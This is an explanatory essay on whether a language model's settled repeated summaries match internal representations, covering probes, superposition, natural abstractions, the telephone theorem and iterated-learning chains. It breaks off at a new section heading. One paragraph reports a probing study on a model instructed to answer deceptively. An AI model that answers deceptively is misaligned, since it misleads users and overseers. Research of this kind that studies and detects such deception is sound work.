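# Do a language model's text summaries match its internal abstractions?

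## What would it mean for a summary to match something inside the model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. People often use these models to summarise documents. If a model repeatedly summarises its own summary, the wording often stops changing after a few rounds, and the line that remains looks like the core of the original text.

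Interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, offers another way to find out what a model has taken from a text. Researchers can record the numbers the model computes as it reads and search them for concepts. This raises the question of whether the stable summary names a concept that the model represents internally and uses. A summary could match the model's internals in several senses, some much harder to establish than others.

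An invented passage will help to keep them apart:

> The council closed Mill Lane bridge in March after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. Shops on the east bank have lost a third of their trade. Repairs will last until autumn.

A model summarises this as "A safety closure is costing local shops trade", and gives the same summary every time. The summary describes one case of a more general concept, a precaution that prevents one harm and causes another. That concept fits a drug recall that leaves patients without medicine as well as it fits the bridge closure. Does anything inside the model correspond to it?

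### Activations, directions and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list at one token position and one layer is an activation. A layer does not overwrite the list it receives. It reads the list, computes something and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step from one layer to the next as

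h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the running total after attention has added its output. The running total, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) reworks the information at each position separately. By the time the model reaches "autumn", the last word of the bridge passage, attention may have carried information from "cracks" and "lost a third" into the activation there. The final position before the model starts to write is therefore a sensible place to look for the gist.

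The entries of the list are poor units of meaning because single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have turned instead to directions in the space of activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction φ, and the projection φ·h measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation h. The idea draws heavily on an older finding that in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

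In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some do. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version survives partly because almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a feature has a linear direction is well defined only for a given model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. The statement "the model has a direction for costly precautions" therefore needs all four to be specified.

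Another problem is that a space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model needs far more concepts than that. But a space with thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles. The superposition hypothesis holds that models use these to store many more features than they have dimensions.

The price is interference, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how high it is. They describe a text by the values z₁, …, z_m of its m features and write the activation as a sum, Σ z_j a_j, where a_j is the direction that represents feature j. Someone who reads off feature i with a probe vector b_i then obtains

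Σ_j z_j ⟨b_i, a_j⟩

which is the wanted feature plus some leakage from every other feature present. The leakage stays small if few features are active at once. With at most k active, a number of dimensions on the order of k² log m is enough to read every feature linearly, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A non-linear reader could manage with fewer dimensions, on the order of k log(m/k). This gap means that an activation can contain a feature as a direction and still not let a linear reader recover it accurately.

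These results show that storing features this way is possible, but not that trained models do it. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis rather than an established fact. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, but such neurons can also arise in networks with enough room for every feature.

### Three ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from activations. For the bridge passage, the label might be "describes a costly precaution", and researchers would need many labelled passages, both with and without such a precaution.

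A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. It needs no labels. Researchers name an entry afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

An intervention adds, removes or swaps a direction in an activation during a run to see what changes downstream. It is the only one of the three tools that tests for cause and effect. A change in the output shows that the intervention had an effect, but not how, because one intervention can disturb several features at once.

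### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The idea that a settled summary should correspond to something inside the model is appealing because of a view about the world that John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. In a box of gas, collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their positions and speeds until those details are useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Plan* that this is a property of the gas, and holds whether the observer is a human, a superintelligence or an alien. Similarly, a gear consists of countless atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict how the gearbox will behave.

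The hypothesis generalises from such cases and has three parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a description much smaller than the system. The second is that these descriptions are the concepts humans use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of minds and learning systems come to use approximately the same concepts.

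Wentworth calls the small description a "summary". In slides for the Topos Institute, Wentworth describes everyday abstraction as summarising the information about a chunk of the world that is relevant far away. One might infer that once a language model's summary has stopped changing, it has shed the detail and names a natural abstraction. The argument would then be that the model must represent this abstraction, because capable learners converge on natural abstractions.

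Two arguments give the inference some support. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argued that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another. An approximate description would therefore be enough to pick one out. If he is right, small differences in wording between summaries would not matter, because the summaries would all pick out the same abstraction. Another commenter observed that learning the abstractions of English speakers helps a system predict English captions. This applies even more strongly to a model trained almost entirely on human text.

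But the argument uses "summary" in two senses. In the hypothesis, a summary is a variable, such as the energy of a gas. The language model produces a sentence, which may stabilize for reasons specific to sentences. Wentworth made a related point about people in the same thread. He said that two speakers can define snow slightly differently while sharing one notion of it, because the brain does not represent a word's meaning as a definition. He also said that naturalness does "not mean that all minds use all abstractions"; islanders near the equator, for example, have no use for the concept of snow.

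Another difficulty is that several short descriptions may be good enough for prediction without any one of them being the right one. One critic in the thread separated the hypothesis that an abstraction is useful from the hypothesis that it is unique. "A safety closure is costing local shops trade" summarizes the bridge passage well. So does "Neglected infrastructure is hurting the local economy", though it requires inferring some neglect from the cracks. A model that consistently gave either summary would look equally stable.

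The hypothesis does not specify what a natural abstraction would look like inside a network. Wentworth's mathematical work on natural latents (variables that several separate parts of a system each reveal, and that account for what those parts have in common) focuses on which information gets passed around, much more than on its format. Wentworth describes how a network represents structure in its environment as a wide-open question. The evidence from existing networks is mixed. According to Barez and colleagues, similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models. The stronger claim, that the internal representations themselves converge on one form, rests mostly on similarity measures whose results later studies found fragile. Someone could therefore accept the whole hypothesis and still have no reason to expect a direction for costly precautions at layer 20 of a particular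 model.

### Four claims of rising strength

A person who says that the bridge summary matches something inside the model could be making any of these claims:

1. Someone can decode the content of the summary from the model's activations.
2. The content has a direction or feature of its own.
3. The model uses that representation when it writes the summary.
4. The model uses the same representation in other tasks.

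Only the last claim describes an internal abstraction in the full sense, meaning a representation of a general concept that the model uses across many contexts. People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the next, so it helps to see how each can be true when the next is false.

If a probe separates passages about costly precautions from other passages almost perfectly, the content is decodable, but the model may still have no feature for costly precautions. It may have separate features for closures, safety inspections and falling income, which the probe combines because of how the researcher labeled the passages. Or the probe may have learned vocabulary, because the training passages kept using "closed", "recalled" and "grounded". *Beyond Decodability* (2026) similarly warns that a probe that seems to find a word's grammatical category may be identifying the word itself. The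 standard check is a control task, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which researchers give word types random labels and test whether the probe learns those too. If it does, its success on the real labels is only weak evidence that the model represents the concept.

A probe can also fail because the human wording divides up the concept differently from the model. Lee and colleagues describe a well-known case, a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces in its activations reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent at the best layer. A true description of the board in terms of black and white would therefore use different variables from the ones the network encodes linearly. The same could happen with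 the bridge if "safety closure" is a newspaper's category and the model sorts such passages by, say, who bears the cost.

Even where a feature exists, a probe for it may not point in the direction that represents it. Garg and colleagues prove that the direction that represents a feature can be almost at right angles to the direction that reads it off, because the reading direction only has to avoid picking up other features. The two directions do coincide if both vectors must have about unit length, but nothing guarantees that a trained model meets that condition.

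Even if the model has a direction that responds only to costly precautions, it could write its summary without using that direction. Attention might copy "closed" and "lost a third of their trade" from the passage, and later layers might arrange them like a local news headline. If a researcher removed the direction, the summary would stay the same. Barez and colleagues would not call this unused direction a feature, since their definition requires causal relevance, but it would pass many of the tests people use to claim they have found features.

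In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap. They applied a probe for true and false statements to the open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively. Using an SAE, they ranked the model's features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only 11 to 14 per cent. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference between the first two groups narrowed to 12 per cent against 8.5 per cent. The evidence is therefore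 stronger for the order of the groups than for the size of the differences, and it comes from one model and one kind of question.

A model can also use information that probes mostly fail to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. At middle layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, though probes recovered little about the count from them. At the last layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but swapping the activations there no longer changed the answer. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a piece of information. Each of the four claims asserts more than the one before it, but a failed test of a weaker claim does not automatically rule out the stronger ones.

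Finally, suppose that removing the direction does change the summary, so that the model now writes "A bridge is under repair until autumn". The model is then using the representation, but perhaps only to summarise news, for example to mark the angle of the story. To find out, a researcher would remove the direction during other tasks, such as advising a factory on whether to recall a heater or continuing a tale in which a captain stays in port and the cargo rots. If those outputs do not change, the direction is part of how the model writes summaries, and calling it a general concept would be an overstatement.

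A negative result here also needs careful interpretation. Researchers have found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that successful steering does not show that this direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Similarly, the model might represent costly precautions in one way when it writes summaries and in another when it gives advice. The summary would then match one of two representations, and whether to say that the model has the concept would be a matter of taste.

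### Accurate about the document, faithful to the model

All four claims concern the model. A summary is faithful if it correctly states what the model represents or uses, and accurate if what it states is true of the document. Accuracy is much easier to check. Anyone can judge whether "A safety closure is costing local shops trade" is accurate by reading the passage about the bridge, but reading the passage doesn't show whether the summary is faithful.

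Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text alone, so a text has its features whether or not a model reads it. A summary's accuracy depends on how well it matches the values of those features, whereas its faithfulness depends on what the model's activations contain and how the model uses them.

A summary can be inaccurate but faithful to what the model represented, as it would be if the model mistook the cracks for flood damage and wrote "Flood damage has closed a bridge". The opposite case is more troublesome because the summary looks like a success. A model could use phrases from the passage to write an accurate sentence about safety and trade without representing the idea of a costly precaution anywhere.

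This problem affects methods that put activations into words. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that standard benchmarks for such methods can be solved without access to the model's internals. The right answer can often be worked out from the input alone. Similarly, a second model that had seen only the passage about the bridge would probably write much the same summary, so its agreement would not be evidence about the first model's activations. To test faithfulness, a researcher needs cases in which the passage and the activations support different answers. For example, one could push the activations towards "flood" while leaving the passage unchanged, then check whether the summary matches the passage or the altered activations.

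## Why do repeated summaries settle, and what does that show?

Repeated summaries can settle for reasons that have little to do with what the text means, so stability alone doesn't show that a summary is the core of the text.

### Fixed points, cycles and stationary distributions

Summarising a summary means applying one operation to its own output. If s₀ is the source text and f stands for the model together with its prompt, then

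s_{n+1} = f(s_n)

After the first round, the model receives only the latest summary, not the source. A fixed point is a text s that f returns unchanged, so f(s) = s. A cycle is a group of texts that the chain repeats in the same order. In a cycle of length two, A produces B and B produces A.

If a model uses greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable next token, so the same input always gives the same output. If its summaries also stay below some maximum length, a chain of repeated summaries must end in a fixed point or a cycle, however good or bad the model is. Only finitely many texts fit within that length, so one must eventually recur, and everything that followed it then recurs as well. But the repetition could in principle take longer to start than anyone could observe, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 texts of twenty tokens.

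Part of the reason chains settle quickly is probably mundane. The first rounds have detail to remove, but once a single sentence remains, the model can follow an instruction to summarise it in one sentence by copying or rewording it, so later rounds produce paraphrases rather than shorter summaries.

In everyday use, models sample their tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same text can lead to different summaries. The chain is then a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, set this up with whole sentences as the states. A transition matrix P holds the probability of moving from each sentence to each other sentence in one round. If a row of probabilities X describes where the chain might start, then XPⁿ describes where it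 might be after n rounds. A stationary distribution π is one that another round leaves alone:

πP = π

The individual text may go on changing in a stationary distribution. Only the probabilities stay fixed.

This kind of stability can mean that the chain has lost the information about its source. Suppose a model has only two possible summaries, A and B, and repeats whichever it receives 90 per cent of the time and switches otherwise. Over a few rounds it will look stable. But a chain that starts at A has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ of being at A after n rounds. That is 90 per cent after one round, 55 per cent after ten and just under 51 per cent after twenty, when the summary is almost no evidence of where the chain started.

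A chain can preserve information about its source indefinitely if there are several separate groups of texts, each of which it cannot leave after entering. Mathematicians call these groups recurrent classes, and a fixed point is the smallest kind. If stories about closures always end in one class and stories about elections in another, readers can still tell from the end of the chain which kind of story it began with. How much information survives depends on the number of classes and on whether the source determines which one the chain enters.

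### What survives a long chain

The best argument for treating a settled summary as an abstraction comes from Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). The theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. The content is usually lost by the end of the line, though a listener might still guess how long the original message was.

Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the versions that follow, each depending only on the one before. The mutual information I(M₀; M_n) measures, in bits, how much the nth version reduces uncertainty about the original. Passing a message on cannot create new information about the original, so

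I(M₀; M_{n+1}) ≤ I(M₀; M_n)

This quantity never rises and can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each step can lose only a tiny amount, so late in a long chain each step must preserve almost all the remaining information. Information that each step preserves only fairly well eventually disappears.

*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* works out the exact condition for variables with finitely many values. A step from M₁ to M₂ loses nothing about M₀ exactly when

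P(M₀ | m₁) = P(M₀ | m₂)

for every pair of values m₁ and m₂ that can occur together. In other words, both versions support the same conclusions about the original. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint, because some function of one message always equals some function of the next. The energy of the gas in Wentworth's box satisfies such a constraint from one moment to the next.

A chain of summaries satisfies the theorem's main assumption because the model sees only the previous summary at each step. On this argument, a summary that survives many rounds carries information that each round conserves. Since natural abstractions are conserved information, the settled summary would express a natural abstraction.

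The weak point of the comparison with a gas is that the laws of physics determine which quantities survive in the gas, while the model and its prompt determine what survives in a chain of summaries. A model that always kept the first proper noun and rewrote everything else would conserve that noun perfectly, and the theorem would apply to it as well as to a thoughtful summariser. The theorem also allows the limit to be zero, so the summaries can settle even after losing everything about the source.

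In a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, Leon Lang objected more generally that the mathematics is close to tautological. On his reading, the theorem establishes that the conditional distribution P(M₀ | M_n) is enough for predicting M₀ from M_n, and that a chain cannot lose information forever. He added that it gives no recipe for finding the conserved quantities in a general system. More important for summaries, he pointed out that the theorem is about predicting one thing, the original message, from evidence at varying distances, while Wentworth's idea of abstraction is about what a nearby object reveals about many distant things. Applied to the bridge passage, the theorem describes what a late summary reveals about the passage. It doesn't show that the summary would help predict bus routes, rents or the next council election.

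The result also concerns the limit of an endless chain of summaries, so it doesn't establish how much information of any particular kind must remain after ten rounds.

Information can survive endless copying if the number of copies keeps growing. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then two to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation σ at every cut. No single string preserves the original length, but the average length of each generation changes less and less, and in the limit it is as good as a single measurement with error σ. A chain of summaries tends to lose this protection because summarising removes repetition. A point that the source makes five times may appear once in the first summary, and one careless rewording can then destroy it.

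### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth's later work replaces the long chain with two conditions on a variable. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from the problem of translating between two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob may explain those parts with different latent variables, which they infer rather than observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's.

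The first condition on her variable Λ is mediation. Once Λ is known, the two parts are independent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Either part is enough, on its own, to determine Λ up to some small error ε:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X₁. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

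Their example is a die of unknown bias that is rolled 1,000 times, with the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the other 500 as X₂. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about X₂ from X₁, so mediation holds. X₁ and X₂ each give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so redundancy approximately holds. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent between X₁ and X₂.

*Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post on the same theory, points out that small changes to the example spoil it. Suppose the bias is replaced with the exact frequency of each face over all the rolls. Anyone who knows those frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the last one by counting, so the rolls are no longer independent given the frequencies, which contain too much detail. Two flips of a biased coin provide too little data. Neither flip comes close to determining the bias, so no good natural latent exists.

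The main theorem is that a variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that each part reveals. With two parts, for example, whatever they have in common must pass through the mediator. If each part alone reveals Λ′, then Λ′ is something they have in common, so the mediator must contain it. The theorem implies that a natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest variable that each part reveals, so two natural latents over the same parts carry the same information.

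The theorem allows for errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The median of a batch shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches nearly always have the same median, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

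Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's exactly when hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, it is the smallest mediator, so Bob's mediator must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his mediator. For Alice's variable to be a function of his in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

If a language model takes Bob's place, this becomes a precise version of the hope behind stable summaries. If a summary expresses a natural latent over two parts of the world, and the model's internal variables account for everything that connects those parts, then the summary's content is a function of the model's internal variables. This result doesn't limit how complicated the function can be, so it supports only the weakest of the four claims about matching, that someone could in principle decode the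 content.

The conclusion also depends on assumptions that nobody has established for language models. The proof requires the two agents to make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, but a model's predictions differ from a person's. Wentworth and Lorell argue intuitively, without proof, that systems with limited internal bandwidth should often represent natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that suffice.

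The theory is still changing. Lorell (2025) reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found one of his and Wentworth's theorems to be wrong, and offered a replacement that uses a different measure of error. That theorem concerned resampling latents and was separate from the translation theorem. In a longer critique, *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) complained that Wentworth had stated most of his definitions and proofs only informally, which makes it easy to confuse conjectures with results. They also distinguished the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant or conserved information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. People often conflate the two, but a stable summary could be evidence for one without bearing on the other.

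### Does a summarising model meet the conditions?

To apply the two conditions to a summary, someone has to choose the parts X₁ and X₂, and the answer depends heavily on the choice.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest one candidate. In some Markov chains, part of the state stays the same over many steps while the rest gets scrambled. That stable part should be an approximate natural latent between the first state and a much later one. In a chain of summaries, X₁ would be the source, X₂ the settled summary, and Λ the content they share.

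Under greedy decoding, the settled summary passes this test automatically. It is a function of the source, so the source determines it, as does the summary itself, and redundancy holds with no error. Mediation also holds, because knowing the settled summary leaves no uncertainty about X₂. Any function of a text would pass for the same reasons, so passing the test in this form doesn't set the settled summary apart. For example, the first letter of an article is a perfect natural latent between the article and its first letter.

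The conditions are harder to meet when the parts are separate pieces of the source. If X₁ is the sentence about the closure of Mill Lane bridge and X₂ is the sentence about the shops, the summary "A safety closure is costing local shops trade" now fails redundancy, which requires each part to contain all the information in the summary. Someone who read only that shops on the east bank had lost a third of their trade could not work out that a safety closure was to blame. Good summaries usually combine information from different sentences, as this one does.

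Now suppose the parts are two newspapers' reports of the same closure. Each report reveals the gist, so redundancy roughly holds, but mediation fails. Someone who knows the gist and sees the bridge called Mill Lane in the first report can predict that the second will use that name too. To make the reports independent, the latent would also have to include the name, the month, the cracks and every other fact they share. A natural latent between the two reports would therefore be much longer than a one-line summary.

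For a general concept like a costly precaution, the parts would have to be large batches of different cases, such as bridge closures, drug recalls and grounded aircraft. Each batch would need enough cases to show what costly precautions have in common, just as each block of 500 rolls shows the bias of the die. A model that summarises one article has only one case, so it is closer to the example of the two coin flips. It may have learned the general concept from the many cases in its training data. If so, the evidence that the concept is natural is in that data, and a settled summary of one article adds very little to it.

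### How a chain can settle on the model's habits

A rival explanation is that repeated summarising removes the source's content and leaves the model's own tendencies. Research on iterated learning, which studies how languages and ideas change as they pass from one learner to the next, has a simple result about this.

Suppose each learner sees some data d produced by the previous learner, infers a hypothesis h and produces new data from it. The learners are Bayesian and share a prior p(h), the probability they give to each hypothesis before seeing any data. Each one chooses a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, p(h | d). The probability of moving from hypothesis h to hypothesis h′ in one generation is then

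T(h′ | h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d | h)

If hypotheses start out distributed according to the prior, then after one generation the probability of h′ is

Σ_h p(h) T(h′ | h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′)

The prior is therefore a stationary distribution. If the chain can reach every hypothesis from every other and isn't periodic, it converges to the prior from any starting point, so the original data eventually make no difference.

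Suppose, as an invented example, that each reader in a chain of summaries must decide whether a story is about the local economy or public safety. Before seeing a summary, each reader gives the economy a 70 per cent probability and safety 30 per cent. The summary they then write suggests the interpretation they chose 60 per cent of the time. If readers choose each interpretation with the probability they give it after seeing the previous summary, about 70 per cent of the chains will be about the economy after a few rounds, even if every source was about safety. If they always pick the more probable interpretation, every chain will be about the economy after one step and stay that way, because a summary that suggests safety raises its probability only from 30 to 39 per cent.

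That second chain is completely stable, but an observer can learn nothing about the source from it. It is stable because the choice rule turns a mild preference into a certainty. Greedy decoding could do something similar to a model's preference for certain phrases, which might come, for example, from training for a house style.

This result may not apply to language models, which don't learn anew in each round and may not behave like Bayesian learners. More importantly, the influence of the first reading fades quickly only if each step passes on little information. If every summary identified its reading unambiguously, the matrix T would leave each reading unchanged, and the chain would never drift towards the prior. The theory allows both outcomes, so we need experiments to find out which occurs with real models and texts.

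### Experiments on paraphrase and translation

Three recent studies ran language models on their own outputs, but none tested repeated summarisation. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied paraphrasing. Geng and colleagues studied rephrasing and round-trip translation (into another language and back), and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied round-trip translation. The last two studies took some of their texts from BookSum, a summarisation dataset, but did not ask the models to shorten them.

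A paraphrase or translation is supposed to preserve all the content, whereas a summary is supposed to drop some, so the paraphrase and translation studies are a poor guide to the early rounds of a summary chain. They should be a better guide to the later rounds, when only a sentence is left and the model has little to do except reword it.

Wang and colleagues had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, and some of the same models paraphrase 400 Chinese sentences. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one went on to the next round. They found that the text usually fell into a cycle of length two. In one chain about the filibuster, GPT-4o-mini called it a "safeguard" in round seven, a "protection" in round eight and a "safeguard" again in round nine. They measured the pattern by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier:

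τ = 1 − (1/(M−2)) Σ d(T_i, T_{i−2})

Here M is the number of rounds, the sum runs from round 3 to round M, and d is the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. In English, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

A fixed point would also score 1, because a text that never changes matches the one from two rounds before, so the score alone doesn't establish a cycle. Comparing every round with every other gives better evidence, because the odd rounds resemble one another, as do the even rounds, but the two groups differ.

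Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to paraphrasing being invertible, meaning that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. They tested four more invertible tasks on paragraphs and found scores of 0.65 for making informal text formal, 0.83 for clarifying, 0.86 for polishing and 0.87 for translating back and forth. Summarising a long article is not invertible, since nobody can recover the article from one line. By this reasoning, a summary chain should not cycle in its early rounds, but it might start once the summary is a single sentence.

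Geng and colleagues ran longer chains and compared greedy decoding with sampling. They took the first sentence of 150 documents from each of three collections (books, film scripts and news) and had four models rephrase each sentence 50 times in a row. With greedy decoding, the chains typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle after a few rounds. With sampling, they kept producing new sentences for much longer. The same model can therefore look stable or unstable depending on the decoding setting, which is unrelated to what the model represents. Longer opening sentences usually led to more variety, though the correlation ranged from about zero or slightly negative for some film scripts to 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini with sampling on the books.

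They also tested 450 whole paragraphs, using GPT-4o-mini with sampling. Complete paragraphs rarely repeated within 50 rounds, but individual sentences often did. Whether a summary appears to have settled could therefore depend on whether you compare whole summaries or single sentences.

Both explanations apply to one of their examples. The source was "We begin with a prologue." Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start". Llama-3.1-8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue." Both models kept the source's prologue, but Llama also dropped "we" and added a mention of a story, which remained in every later round that the example shows. Someone who saw only the end of the chain couldn't tell which part came from the source and which part the model had added.

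The results for repeated translation were less reassuring. Mohamed and colleagues took 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of the same three types of collection and had a model translate them into another language and back 100 times. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored factuality by checking each claim in the output against the original. The score fell faster through Thai than through French. On news articles, its average gradient was −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai for Llama-3.1-8B, and −0.007 and −0.038 for Mistral-7B. Lower temperatures, which make sampling less random, and more restrictive prompts reduced the decline.

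Their example begins with a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By round ten, a bus has been fined $50,000. By round fifty, the bus has received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. By round 100, a small car has received the compensation, and the summary still includes the explosion.

The number 50,000 survived all 100 rounds, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout. The driver's responsibility, which most readers would consider the point of the story, disappeared. The invented explosion lasted at least fifty rounds. This fits the telephone theorem well, since the chain kept whatever each step was likely to copy. It counts against the idea that what survives a chain is the abstraction. However, a single example chosen to illustrate distortion cannot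 show how often this happens, and summarising might preserve the main point better than translation through Thai.

### A hundred articles and three kinds of stability

How much a settled summary says about its source has an exact measure, and the measure is independent of how stable the summary is. Take 100 different articles and summarise each one repeatedly until the text stops changing. Pick one of the articles at random and call it A, and call its final summary S. The information that S carries about A is

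I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The first term is the uncertainty about which summary will appear. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the article.

Suppose first that each of the 100 articles ends in its own summary, the same one every time. The summary then identifies the article, so it carries log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 bits of information about it.

Now suppose the model has only four final summaries, such as "A local decision has had mixed effects", and the article determines which one appears. If 25 articles lead to each summary, the summary carries log₂(4) = 2 bits of information about the article, which narrows the possibilities from 100 articles to 25.

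Finally, suppose the model ends with one of the same four templates but chooses it at random, regardless of the article. There are still two bits of uncertainty about which template will appear, and knowing the article removes none of it, so the summary carries 2 − 2 = 0 bits of information about the article.

| How the chains end | Information about the article | Unchanged by another round of summarising? | Same ending if rerun from the article? |
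|---|---|---|---|
| 100 distinct summaries | 6.64 bits | Always | Always |
| Four templates, fixed by the article | 2 bits | Always | Always |
| Four templates, chosen regardless of the article | 0 bits | Always | One time in four |

A researcher cannot distinguish these three cases by summarising the final text again, because it comes back unchanged in all of them. Running the chain once per article is not enough either, because a table of 100 articles and their final templates looks the same whether the articles determined the templates or chance did. The researcher has to run the whole chain again from each original article. All 100 endings will match the earlier ones in the second case, but only about 25 will in the third.

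Greedy decoding makes this check useless because a repeated run always gives the same result. The template then depends on the article by definition, but it might depend on something trivial, such as whether the article opens with a date. In that case, the two bits would be about the source but unrelated to its meaning.

The number of bits is therefore only a first test. If 25 of the 100 articles describe a costly precaution, then whether a given article does so is 0.81 bits of information. The four templates could carry all of that information if one of them appeared for exactly those 25 articles, or none of it if a quarter of the articles under each template described a costly precaution. Even the 100 distinct summaries might differ only in the name of a town. They would still identify every article, but a reader couldn't tell from them which articles describe costly precautions without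 already knowing which town went with which story.

### Why agreement between models adds less than it seems

If five models from different companies settle on the same summary, that doesn't prove the text determined it. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this kind of agreement, but shared habits would also produce it, and there is direct evidence that the models share habits.

Wang and colleagues found that the two-step cycle remained when they switched between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from one round to the next, and when they switched among four different prompts. They also found that the other models' paraphrases became more predictable to Llama3-8B as the rounds went on. They conclude that several models tend towards the same statistically favoured wording. A summary that stays the same when the prompt or model changes could therefore do so because the models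 favour similar phrasing.

However, Geng and colleagues found that different models usually ended in different sentences, as with the prologue. When they alternated GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the chain produced varied sentences, but some still recurred. The two studies are compatible, because one measured how similar and predictable the texts were and the other counted exact repetitions. Together they suggest that models share some preferences and differ in others.

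Even a modest chance that models share habits makes their agreement much weaker evidence that the source fixes the template. Suppose that each of five models could end in any of four templates. If the source fixes the template, all five will agree. If each model follows an independent habit, the chance that they all agree is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, so agreement is 256 times as likely if the source fixes the template. But suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that any habits are shared. The chance of agreement from habit alone rises to 0.2 + 0.8/256, or about 0.203, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. Adding more models hardly helps, since even with a thousand the ratio would still be 5 to 1.

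Mixing models doesn't reliably correct their errors either. When Mohamed and colleagues had Llama and Mistral share the translations between English and French, the chain lost more of the original than either model did alone. With Thai, the mixed chain did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone.

Agreement between models is more informative when their summaries change with the source. If five models all settle on one template for the bridge closure and all move to another for a football report, a single phrase that they favour for every text cannot explain the agreement. But they could still all be reacting to the word "closed". The agreement is also between texts, so it doesn't show whether the models have similar internal features, which is a separate question with its own evidence.

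## Can a probe find a summary's content in the activations?

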